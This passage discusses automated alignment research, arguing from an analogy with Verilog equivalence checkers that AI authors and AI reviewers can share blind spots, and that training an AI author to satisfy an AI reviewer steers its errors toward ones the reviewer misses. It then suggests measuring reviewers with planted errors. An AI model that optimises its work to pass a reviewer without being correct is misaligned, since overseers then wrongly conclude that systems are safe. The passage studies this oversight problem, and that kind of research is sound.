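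The main objection is that the author and the reviewer may make the same mistakes, as a synthesis tool and an equivalence checker can when both misread Verilog in the same way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen in research on making advanced AI safe, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of that research has no clear measure of success and is hard for people to supervise, so human and AI reviewers could overlook the same systematic error and wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

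Extra reviewers, like extra equivalence checkers, add little if they miss the same errors. Rewarding an AI author for satisfying an AI reviewer could make the problem worse. The author would learn to avoid only the mistakes the reviewer catches, so the remaining errors would increasingly be ones the reviewer misses. A reviewer from another developer might catch some of them, if it had learned different habits.

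Researchers could measure part of the problem by planting errors in good papers and recording which ones each reviewer misses, much as Hasting altered one cell to compare equivalence checkers. They would also need to include unaltered papers to see how often a reviewer objects to sound work. But people can only plant mistakes they know how to recognize, so a good result would provide little evidence about errors that both people and AI systems overlook.
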